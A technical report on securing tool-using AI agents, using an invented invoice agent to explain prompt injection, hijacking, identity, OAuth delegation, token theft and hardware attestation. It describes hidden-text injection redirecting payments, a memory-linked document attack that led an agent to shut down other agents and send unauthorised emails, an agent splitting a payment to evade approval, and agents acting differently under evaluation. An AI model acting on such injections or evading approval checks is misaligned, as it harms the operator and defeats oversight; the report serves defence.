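# Security architecture for tool-using AI agents whose identity and running state cannot be fully verified

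## What an operator can and cannot verify about a running agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Organisations use agents to read mail, change code, look up records and handle payments. An agent's security architecture consists of the identities, permissions, network boundaries and checks that determine what the agent can reach and how much damage results when it goes wrong.

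Most of the methods were developed to protect staff accounts and conventional software. They rely on two assumptions, that an organisation can establish who or what is making a request and that it can then roughly predict what the requester will do. Both assumptions are weak for agents. The organisation often cannot confirm which model is answering. It cannot easily tell whether stray text has redirected the agent, and it cannot derive the agent's next action even from the parts it knows completely.

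In this report, the operator is the organisation that deploys an agent and gives it access to its systems. A developer builds the model, the agent software or a tool, and these often come from three different companies.

### One cycle of an invoice agent

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic loop an agent follows. The agent receives instructions, fetches more context based on them, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. It may repeat this loop several times before it finishes.

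Take an invented example. A wholesaler runs an agent that reads supplier emails, looks up purchase orders and queues payments. The agent software runs on the wholesaler's own servers. The model sits behind an API, a network interface for programs, which the model developer runs in its own data centres. One cycle goes like this:

1. An email arrives with an invoice for €4,180 against purchase order 7731. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, fetches it from the mailbox.
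2. The harness builds one long text. It contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, such as "pay only invoices that match an open order"), descriptions of the available tools, notes kept from earlier invoices, and the email. The harness sends all this to the model developer's API, together with settings such as the name of the model it wants.
3. The model developer's servers run the model on the text and return more text, in this case a structured request to look up order 7731. So far nothing has happened in the order or payment systems.
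4. The harness parses the request and calls the order system with a credential that the operator issued. Back comes the order: same supplier, same amount, and the supplier's bank account on file.
5. The harness appends the order to the text and sends the whole thing again. This time the model returns a request to queue €4,180 to that account.
6. The harness calls the payment queue, which records the payment. A last call to the model yields a note for the agent's memory, say that this supplier bills freight separately.

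The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, so the model never touches the payment system itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses separate terms for model output, agent decision and agent action. The distinction is useful because every action in the example passes through machines that the wholesaler controls. The wholesaler can check actions there, even though the step that produced the request ran somewhere else.

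The model developer controls what happens in step 3 of the cycle each time it runs. The operator controls the harness, the order records and the credentials. Nobody at the wholesaler controls the wording of the email, which may come from the supplier, someone who broke into the supplier's mailbox, or anyone who knows the address for invoices. That wording enters the same input as the operator's instructions.

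### The runtime state

A running agent's runtime state is everything that determines what it does next. The operator can check several parts of this state with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a match with an approved value shows that the component is the approved one. The table applies this to the invoice agent.

| Part | Who holds it | Hash possible? | Changes during a session? | What the operator still does not know |
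| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Model developer | By the model developer only | Rarely, though the developer can replace them between two calls | Which weights produced a given answer |
| Harness code | Operator | Yes | No, unless it loads plug-ins or updates itself | Whether the approved code has flaws or planted functions |
| System prompt | Operator; the model developer receives a copy with each call | Yes | Seldom | Whether the model will follow it when other text conflicts with it |
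| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool; the harness loads them | Yes, at each load | Possibly, at each reload | Whether the tool does what its description states |
| Memory | Operator | Yes, but there is rarely an approved value to compare it with | Yes | Which notes go back to an outsider's text |
| Context (the full text of the current call) | The harness assembles it; the model developer's servers process it | Yes, but it is new each time | At every step | Whether some passage in it will redirect the model |
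| Settings | Operator sends them; the model developer applies them | The operator's copy only | Seldom | Whether the developer's servers applied them |
| Credentials | Operator | Possible but of little use; issuer and expiry matter more | On renewal | Who else has a copy |

An operator can easily verify the harness and the system prompt. Tool definitions are harder to verify because many agents load them from separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and a server can change its descriptions at any time. A hash of the agent's memory and context is mostly useful as a record. The operator can use it afterwards to confirm what the agent had in its context, but can't use it to check the context beforehand because there is no list of good contexts to compare it against.

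*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model (its weights) from that of a configured agent (its prompt and tool grants) and that of the process running on a particular machine. An agent may also carry authority that a person or organisation delegated to it. The paper warns that people who conflate these end up solving the wrong problem, and the wholesaler could easily do so. The wholesaler can prove to its payment system that the right process is calling, but this proof contains no information about the weights. A developer's model card discloses a model's training and intended use, but the paper notes that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card.

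### Three gaps between checking and knowing

The last column of the table mixes three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An operator cannot fully verify a component that runs on someone else's machines. The wholesaler sends text to an address and gets text back. The certificate check behind any https connection confirms that the address belongs to the model developer. The answer also carries a model name, but the developer's server supplies that name and could give the same one for a cheaper model or a newer version. The operator also would not see any instructions that the developer's servers added to its prompt. To check these things, the operator needs evidence from the developer's machines, such as remote attestation, which is signed proof of what a machine is running.

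A component can also change after the operator checks it, so even an operator who owns the machine may be wrong about the component's current state. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents in healthcare, describes an attack that Shapira and colleagues documented. An outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution", which they stored in an online document that outsiders could edit and that was linked from the agent's memory file. Malicious instructions later appeared in the document as "holidays", each prescribing some behaviour, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove users from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. If a memory file contains only a link, editing the linked document doesn't change the file's hash, so an operator would not detect the edit even by checking the file every minute.

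Even if the wholesaler held the weights, the harness and the full context, with every byte hashed and approved, it still couldn't determine the agent's next action from them. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can give different outputs on the same input. The usual reason is sampling. For each next token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a score z for every candidate, and the server draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. The top-scoring token is certain to be chosen only in the limit as T approaches zero.

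An error rate too low to show up in a test can still matter when an agent handles many invoices. If, for illustration, the agent mishandles one invoice in a thousand, a test on 100 invoices would show no error about nine times in ten. At 200 invoices a day, the same agent would make at least one error on roughly 18 per cent of days. Setting the temperature to zero would make reruns of an old email more repeatable, but it wouldn't help the operator predict how the agent will handle a new one.

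### Prompt injection

Outsiders can exploit this unpredictability. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The injection is direct when the outsider types it to the agent, and indirect when it arrives inside something the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's reply. The indirect kind is the worry for the invoice agent. Below a genuine-looking invoice, an attacker might write in white letters on a white background that the order database is out of date, that automated systems must use the following account number, and that no confirmation is needed. A clerk who opened the email would not see these lines, but the model would receive them like any other text.

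*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in four allied countries, describes a similar case, in which a prompt in a phishing email causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

Prompt injection works because the model receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any email it reads as one sequence of tokens. Model developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model enforces the boundary. Databases once had a comparable weakness, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no separate channel for data, so *Caging the Agents* treats prompt injection as a structural feature rather than a fixable bug.

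That strong claim does not mean that every injection works, because partial defences exist. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) mention spotlighting, which helps a model tell trusted instructions from untrusted data, and StruQ, which puts instructions and data into a structured prompt. They still design for some attacks getting through. An architecture needs only the weaker claim that nobody can promise the operator an attack success rate of zero and that the attacker can send as many emails as they like.

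### Four failures, and what a valid login does about them

Suppose the payment queue accepts any request with the invoice agent's valid credential. We can test this ordinary login check against four failures.

Login blocks an impostor, meaning a program or person that pretends to be the agent, if it lacks the agent's credential. This protection works only if someone checks the credential. *Caging the Agents* recounts another of Shapira's cases, in which an attacker spoofed an identity by changing a display name across channels and then compromised the agent completely. The credential must also stay secret, because an impostor with a stolen key passes the login too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them badly.

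An altered agent logs in with its own credential, but some component differs from what the operator approved. A library update may have brought malicious code into the harness, someone may have edited the system prompt, or the model developer may have switched models. The login still succeeds because the credential belongs to an account or a process and doesn't depend on the agent's components. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the container and its content. Current mechanisms authenticate a token or a certificate, but don't verify the weights, the prompt or the purpose of the next tool call.

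The Australian guidance describes a scenario close to the wholesaler's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. No login fails during the attack, and detection is delayed because the logs show a trusted agent at work and look legitimate.

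An authorised agent is hijacked when an outsider redirects it. Its credential is still genuine, and every approved component may still be in place. Li and colleagues define this failure for agents on supercomputing clusters and check the usual defences against it. The agent passes authentication, and it passes authorisation because it has all the permissions of the user who launched it. Network monitoring shows encrypted traffic to an approved model API, and data-leak detection software can't interpret the contents. Analysis of user behaviour shows an agent doing roughly its usual job.

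Some of their argument is specific to supercomputers, where different users' jobs share file systems and machines. They also describe data leaving inside prompts to the model API, but they assume an attacker who neither controls the model developer's servers nor reads the encrypted traffic, so the attacker would still need some way to collect the data, perhaps an account with the same developer. The core of the argument depends on neither detail. At the wholesaler, the attacker steals money through the payment itself, so no data has to leave. The queue receives a well-formed request from the right agent for a plausible amount, and only the account number is wrong.

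Finally, an agent can overstep without any attacker. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming: the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. If the invoice agent were told to clear the backlog by Friday and to get a manager's approval for any payment above €10,000, it could split a €14,000 invoice into two payments of €7,000 to avoid the approval step. Here too, the login would be valid, and an inspection of the agent's components would find nothing wrong. Tests before deployment give limited assurance because, as the guidance also warns, agents may change their behaviour during evaluation.

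Login checks guard only against impostors. Hashes and attestation can catch some alterations to an agent. But if an agent is hijacked or oversteps its authority, its credential and approved components may look the same as in normal operation. The difference is in its requests, so the operator has to stop the harmful ones or limit what any request can do.

### Zero trust, and the subjects it had in mind

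Zero trust is the obvious place to start because it gives no trust based on network location. Older corporate networks put a firewall around the outside and largely trusted whatever was within, so an attacker who got in could move from system to system. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), published by NIST as SP 800-207, recommends that an organisation plan as though an attacker were already inside and hold a request from its own server room to the same requirements as one from a café.

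A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point passes or blocks it accordingly. Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to the gate area of an airport, where all passengers and crew are treated as trusted because they have passed through the security checkpoint. The aim is to make this zone as small as possible by moving the enforcement point closer to whatever it protects. For the wholesaler, this means putting an enforcement point in front of the payment queue itself instead of at the edge of the finance network. Permission to look up orders then does not give an agent access to the queue.

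The decision to grant access can depend on the requester's identity, the state of its machine (software versions, missing patches), its past behaviour and the sensitivity of the resource. Each grant covers one session and gives only the privileges the task needs.

Rose and colleagues define a "subject" to include applications and other non-human entities as well as people, so agents are not excluded. But their checks work best on subjects with settled habits. For example, an alert goes off when a human resources employee who typically opens 20 to 30 staff records a day opens more than 100, and an accountant who logs in at midnight from an unfamiliar place has to meet stricter criteria. The invoice agent, by contrast, works at any hour, and its volume depends on how much mail arrives. Even if the system flagged a hijacked agent and asked it to authenticate again, the agent would pass, because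 it is still the agent it claims to be. The machine would also pass its check, because a hijack through an email leaves the harness fully patched.

An agent's state can also change after it has been checked. SP 800-207 allows the evaluation behind a grant of access to have happened only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a payroll program, since the same code will be running a minute later, but an agent can read an email between two calls and start following someone else's instructions. The payroll program also has a known set of functions, from which an administrator can write its permissions. For agents, Booth and colleagues ask their readers how to establish least privilege when the required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

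Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still access whatever the account is allowed to access. They also call the authentication of AI and other software agents that manage security systems an "open issue" and warn that an attacker might trick such an agent into performing a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform, a pattern known as the confused deputy. Their warning concerns security administration, but the invoice agent has the same weakness and has access to a payment queue.

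Li and colleagues call the existing form of zero trust necessary but insufficient for agents, which seems right. It limits how far a bad request can spread, but it helps much less when the same agent, under the same credential, may send a good request and a bad one within a minute. The premise of zero trust applies to agents better than its checks do, because an operator that already plans for an attacker on its network can also plan for an attacker's words in its agent's context.

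NIST has not yet turned this into instructions. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session announcement. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), summarises the comments and invites more, but the planned practice guide has not been published. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports a consensus among filings to a separate NIST request on agent security that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents. The concept paper limits the first round of work to agents inside an enterprise, where control and visibility are greater, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The invoice agent falls within that scope,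 although the model that picks its actions runs where the wholesaler has very little control or visibility.

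## Agent identities, credentials and delegated authority

The wholesaler's payment queue can apply special rules to the invoice agent only if it can distinguish the agent from the clerks. This is impossible when the agent uses an employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on comments on the concept paper, calls this a common pattern. If the invoice agent used the login of a clerk, Maria Keller, the log would look the same whether Keller queued a payment herself, the agent queued it on her instructions, or the agent queued it because of an email she never saw.

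Developers also often give an agent an API key, a long random string that a service accepts in place of a login. API keys are quick to set up, but NIST points out that they do not prove identity, because anyone who has the key can call the service. A key also usually gives access to the whole service. People leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and NIST warns that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find stray credentials and use them to gain privileges.

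NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The wholesaler would do this by giving the running harness an identity and recording whose authority it is using.

### Issuing an identity to a running program

A program that needs a password to fetch its credentials only moves the problem back a step, because someone has to store the password. Workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program instead of a person, avoids this by checking where and how the program runs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

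1. An administrator registers the agent with the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, `spiffe://wholesaler.example/agents/invoice`, with conditions that a process must meet to receive it. The process might have to run on a particular machine, under the user account "invoice", from a particular program file.
2. Each machine runs a small SPIRE helper program (SPIRE calls it an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI). When the helper first starts, it has to prove to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. In a cloud, it can present a document that the cloud provider signed for that virtual machine. In the wholesaler's own server room, it might use a one-time code from an administrator or a key inside the machine's security chip.
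3. The harness starts and asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It presents no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, which account runs it and which program file it came from. The administrator can also have the helper compute a hash of that file. If the harness runs in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs, the helper can check the container's image.
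5. If the answers match the entry, the harness receives a private key and a certificate that the SPIRE server has signed. The certificate is in X.509 format, the same one that websites use, and contains the SPIFFE name.
6. The harness presents the certificate when it connects to the order system and proves that it holds the private key. The order system presents its own certificate in return.

The certificate lasts one hour by default, and the helper renews it about halfway through. Someone who copies the key and certificate once can therefore use them only until that certificate expires.

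SPIRE's developers call steps 2 and 4 node attestation and workload attestation, terms that are easily confused with remote attestation. In remote attestation, the hardware signs measurements of the software, and a checker elsewhere compares them with approved values. In step 4, the evidence comes from the operating system of the machine that runs the harness, so an intruder with full control of that machine can fake it. The order system receives only a name, not the evidence, and relies on SPIRE's check. A key in a security chip doesn't provide remote attestation by itself, since it proves which machine sent the request but not what software that machine has loaded.

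The optional file hash also can't detect changes to a harness that is a Python script. The operating system reports the Python interpreter as the program file, and the interpreter's hash stays the same whatever the script contains. Checking the container image covers more because the image normally includes the script.

### Acting for a person

A SPIFFE name identifies the agent but not the person it works for. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that one agent may act for several people or organisations within a single task and hand parts of the work to subagents. The order system must then identify both the caller and the person or organisation it is acting for.

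OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, handles this with tokens. An authorisation server gives a program a token that grants it certain permissions for a limited time. If the invoice agent received a token identical to Keller's, the order system again could not tell the two apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, also allows delegation, in which the token identifies both Keller and the agent.

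Say Keller signs in at nine and starts the day's invoices. The harness sends the authorisation server two tokens, one for Keller and one that proves its own identity, and asks for permission to read orders through the order tool. The server checks both tokens, applies the wholesaler's rules and returns a new one. In abridged form, without the issuer, expiry time and signature, it looks like this:

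```json
{
  "sub": "maria.keller",
  "aud": "order-tool",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://wholesaler.example/agents/invoice" }
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the only system that should accept the token, and the scope lists what the token permits.

Now suppose the order tool has to fetch the supplier's bank account from a separate supplier register. It goes back to the authorisation server, presents the token it received along with its own identity, and gets a token for the register:

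```json
{
  "sub": "maria.keller",
  "aud": "supplier-register",
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://wholesaler.example/tools/orders",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://wholesaler.example/agents/invoice" }
  }
}
```

Keller is still the subject. The order tool is now the actor, and the invoice agent is one level down, so the token records the chain. But under RFC 8693 that history is only informational, so the register must base its decision on Keller and the order tool and ignore the invoice agent. If the wholesaler wants a rule such as "the invoice agent may never obtain employees' bank details, even through another tool", the authorisation server has to apply it when it issues the second token.

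RFC 8693 also leaves it to the authorisation server whether permissions shrink from one hop to the next, so a badly configured server could return a token with broader permissions than the one it received. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that carries a request's context along the whole chain and is meant to help ensure that authority narrows with each delegation.

An invoice that arrives at 02:14 causes a different problem, because Keller is asleep. The harness could keep a long-lived token in her name, but that recreates the stored secret that workload identity was supposed to remove. It could instead act in its own name, with no user in the token. The record would then show more accurately that no person took part in the job, but the wholesaler would have to set the agent's permissions directly and couldn't rely on Keller's as an upper limit.

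### Why a tool should not forward its token

The order tool could skip the second exchange and send the agent's token straight to the supplier register. The register ought to refuse the token because its audience is wrong. Under deadline pressure, though, an administrator might switch off the audience check to get the chain working.

With audience checks off, any tool the agent uses could misuse the token the agent sends it. Suppose the wholesaler also connects the agent to an outside developer's freight calculator. The calculator could present the agent's token to the supplier register, which would accept it as valid and log the invoice agent as the caller. Even a tool that forwards tokens without malicious intent makes the log unreliable, because the systems behind it can't tell its requests from the agent's.

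MCP relies on OAuth for authorisation, as Booth and colleagues note, and its authorisation specification prohibits forwarding tokens. Under the November 2025 revision, the agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for other recipients. A server that calls another API needs a separate token for that call. However, MCP makes authorisation optional, and tools that run as local processes get their credentials from their environment instead. The wholesaler can't look inside an outside developer's server to see whether it complies. But it can make its own systems check the audience of every token, which blocks forwarded tokens whatever the tool's developer did.

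Tools can also collect credentials through elicitation, MCP's mechanism for requesting more information from the user in the middle of a task. NIST warns that elicitation can be used to obtain a user's login, which would let the agent impersonate that user. The MCP specification advises against using it for sensitive information.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Unless the operator takes extra steps, the tokens described so far are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for passwordless login, says such tokens can be "lifted and shifted" to another device. Its *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) argues that attackers who can no longer get past the login will try to steal the tokens issued after it. This applies especially to agents, which may log in once and then make thousands of calls with tokens.

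A key-bound token works only with a private key that the agent keeps secret. OAuth has two common ways to bind a token to a key.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) requires the harness to prove in each request that it holds the private key tied to its token. The harness creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the harness sends a short message, signed with the private key, containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving system checks that the signing key matches the fingerprint in the token, so a thief who has only the token can't produce a valid message.

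RFC 8705 binds the token to the harness's certificate by including a hash of that certificate in the token. The receiving system compares this hash with that of the certificate the harness used to open the connection. This suits an operator that already runs SPIRE, but each renewal produces a certificate with a different hash, so the harness also has to fetch new tokens.

Both methods protect against tokens that leak through a log, a tool or a backup. They don't help if an attacker controls the machine where the harness runs, because the attacker can then use the key just as the harness does, but leaks may well be more common.

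### The theft of the Drift tokens

Salesloft's Drift was an AI chat agent for sales. Customers connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those accounts. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens. According to Kovalsky, an engineering director at the security company Netskope, the attackers copied data from more than 700 organisations and then searched it for further credentials. Google's threat analysts, who investigated the thefts, described the 700 as potentially affected, which is the safer reading. According to the analysts, the thefts from Salesforce lasted from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

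Salesloft reports that the attackers had access to its GitHub account, where it stored code, between March and June 2025, and that they later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens there. This contradicts Kovalsky's claim that nobody had to breach Drift itself. His point still holds for the customers, because the attackers did not need to break into any customer's network and the requests reached Salesforce with genuine tokens.

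Whether key-bound tokens would have prevented this depends on where Drift kept its keys. The attackers were inside the environment that held the tokens, so they could have taken any keys stored with the tokens. If the keys had been in a hardware module that signs on request but never releases a key, the attackers could have made requests only while they had access to that environment. Narrower permissions would have helped in either case, because the tokens carried the same broad access that Drift used for all its work.

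The wholesaler runs its own harness, so its tokens stay on its own servers. If it bought the invoice agent as a hosted service, the agent's developer would hold the tokens for the wholesaler's mailbox and payment queue, probably in the same place as every other customer's tokens.

### A registry of authorised agents

An organisation can withdraw an agent's tokens only if it knows the agent exists. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommends a registry of authorised agents. Kovalsky summarises its core instruction as knowing exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and reviewing that inventory as the agent's access changes.

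The wholesaler's entry for the invoice agent might contain its SPIFFE name, the employee responsible for it, its purpose, the approved harness version, the model it calls, its tools and permissions, and the date its approval expires. Such entries go out of date quickly. Kovalsky describes how an agent's access grows when it inherits the permissions of a system it connects to, when a developer adds a tool to solve an immediate problem, or when someone grants broad access because it is faster to set up.

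The wholesaler therefore has to compare the registry with what is running, which no single source shows. SPIRE's records show which programs received certificates. The authorisation server records which programs hold tokens and with what permissions. Network logs show which machines contact model developers' APIs, and the developers' bills show which API keys are in use.

If the comparison finds a machine in the sales department that sends thousands of requests a day to a model API but isn't in the registry, the wholesaler can block its traffic until someone claims it. If a registered agent hasn't requested a certificate for two months, the wholesaler should probably revoke its permissions. The hardest mismatch to spot is an agent that is registered and running but has gained a permission nobody approved. To find it, the wholesaler has to compare individual permissions as well as names.

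An agent running on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account may not appear as an agent in any of these records. NIST notes that such local deployments make it hard to maintain a central register of agent identities. Network logs may still show the calls to the model, but in the systems the agent uses, its actions will look like the employee's.

Visibility into AI systems seems poor at present. In a May 2026 survey of 275 IT and security leaders in US federal agencies, which Kovalsky cites, 24 per cent reported high or complete visibility into AI systems' use of APIs. Yet 78 per cent agreed that agencies should manage agents as entities in their own right within zero trust. Kovalsky's employer, Netskope, sponsored the survey and sells products for this problem, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

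### The state of the standards

Most of the standards above are older than today's agents, and the open question is how to combine them. The NIST concept paper of February 2026 lists SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP as candidates, along with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM could keep a registry consistent with the actual accounts. NIST left external agents for later, so its first round of work will not cover how to identify a supplier's agent that sends invoices to the wholesaler and answers the wholesaler's queries.

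Some of the responses asked for protections beyond identity. SpruceID, a digital identity company, compared prompt injection to fooling a face scanner with a fake face. Designers of biometric systems expect such attempts and use several layers of protection. The company wants NIST to treat injection with the same rigour, including by limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the measures most often requested in filings to NIST's separate request on agent security included agent identities with narrowly scoped credentials and a layer that enforces rules deterministically, so that the same request always gets the same decision.

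On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (2025), was meant for federal agencies and cloud providers in general, but the concept paper proposes applying it to agents. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and deployment, according to *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the head of a security company. The concept paper's three use cases include software development and office work, which is the closest of the three to the invoice agent.

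On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and co-authors, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's decisions about what to try, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

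The tenets cover both consumer and enterprise uses, and NIST plans demonstrations in both settings, so the project has widened since February. Consumer agents are harder to handle because a company has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if they share a login. The FIDO Alliance is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as early-stage.

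Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. For now, operators have to assemble their own systems from standards that each cover part of the problem. NIST plans a practice guide with complete example systems and details of how to build them.

### What a valid credential proves

Suppose the wholesaler has done all of this. At 11:40, the payment queue receives a request with an unexpired token that identifies Keller and the invoice agent and is bound to a certificate from SPIRE, and every check passes. Unless someone has compromised the authorisation server, SPIRE or the agent's machine, the wholesaler can be confident that the request comes from a process that met the registered conditions, and that its own rules allow this process to queue payments for Keller.

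Much of this evidence is older than the request. SPIRE may have checked the process half an hour ago. Keller signed in at nine, before the email that prompted the payment arrived at 11:38. Her delegation shows that she let the agent handle invoices, but she has not seen this invoice.

The credential is also not tied to the payment details. A DPoP message covers the request's method and address but not its body, which contains the amount and the account number. Neither this message nor a signature over the body would identify the model. A body signature would prove only that the harness sent those details, and a hijacked agent's harness would sign an attacker's account number in the same way.

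The SPIFFE name also doesn't distinguish one job from another. If the wholesaler runs two copies of the harness under the same conditions, both receive the same name, and each copy processes many emails under it. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. The wholesaler could keep the fixed name and have the authorisation server issue a separate token for each invoice, containing the invoice number. An investigator could then trace a fraudulent payment to a single email, and the wholesaler could cancel that token without stopping its other work.

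## Remote attestation of the agent's code and hardware

SPIRE relies on what the operating system reports about the harness, and an intruder with full control of the machine can fake that report. Remote attestation instead relies on a record signed by the hardware, which the wholesaler can demand before the agent receives a credential.

### One exchange, from challenge to credential

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the field a common vocabulary. It defines roles without prescribing a protocol. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. For example, a bank's server might refuse to transact with a system unless the verifier's result shows that the system is in a good state.

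At the wholesaler, the attester is the server that runs the harness, and the relying party is the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens. The security team runs the verifier as a small separate service. An exchange could go like this:

1. The server starts. As each piece of software loads, the machine records a measurement of it, which is a cryptographic hash of the component.
2. The harness generates a new key pair and requests a token. The authorisation server replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
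3. The harness passes the nonce and a hash of its new public key to the attestation hardware. The hardware puts both into a report with the measurements and signs the report with a key that is supposed never to leave the chip.
4. The authorisation server forwards the report to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the approved values for, say, harness version 4.2.
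5. The verifier returns its result, and the authorisation server applies its own rules to it. It might still let version 4.1 read orders but no longer let it queue payments.
6. The authorisation server issues a token that works only with the key pair from step 2.

Without the nonce, an intruder could record a good report, alter the harness and then send the old report again. An altered machine could also forward the nonce to an unaltered one and pass off the answer as its own, but it couldn't use the token it got back, because that requires the private key from the key pair, which it doesn't have.

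Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model, because the relying party sends the evidence to a verifier, as an employer sends out a job applicant's claims to be checked. In their passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to each system it uses. This saves work when an agent calls ten systems, but each system then relies on a check that may be hours old.

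The verifier also depends on other people's honesty and care. The manufacturer vouches for the chip, and whoever builds the harness supplies the approved values. Anyone who can edit the verifier's list of these values can approve an altered harness.

### Measurements and hash chains

A server loads many components, and a security chip has little room to store a hash of each. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in most business computers, therefore combines them into a running value:

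new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. The running value starts at zero when the machine boots. Software can add a measurement to it but can't set it to an arbitrary value.

A toy hash function shows the effect. It joins two two-digit numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the base system has the measurement 41, the approved harness 27 and the system prompt 63. Someone then alters the harness, which changes its measurement to 28.

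| Component loaded | With the approved harness | With the altered harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base system | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Harness | 4127 gives 53 | 4128 gives 54 |
| System prompt | 5363 gives 28 | 5463 gives 31 |

The system prompt is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each step includes the result of the one before. Loading the prompt before the approved harness also changes the final value, to 3. An intruder could easily defeat the toy function by also changing the prompt so that its measurement becomes 60, since 5460 gives 28 again. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

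The final value shows that something differs but not what, so the machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and looks for the unfamiliar entry.

Software has to measure each component before starting it because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the TPM doesn't collect the measurements itself. In their example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel could then measure an application. The bootloader must not be able to change the record of its own measurement. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

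The wholesaler can choose what the last layer measures. For a harness written in Python, that layer should measure the script or the container image, not just the interpreter.

Updates are the main nuisance in daily use, because a security patch changes the final value just as malware does. The wholesaler has to add the patched version to the approved list before installing it, or the invoice agent won't get a token after the next restart.

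### Trusted execution environments

A hash chain records what the machine loaded, but it doesn't stop the machine's owner, or an intruder with administrator rights, from changing the memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to its contents.

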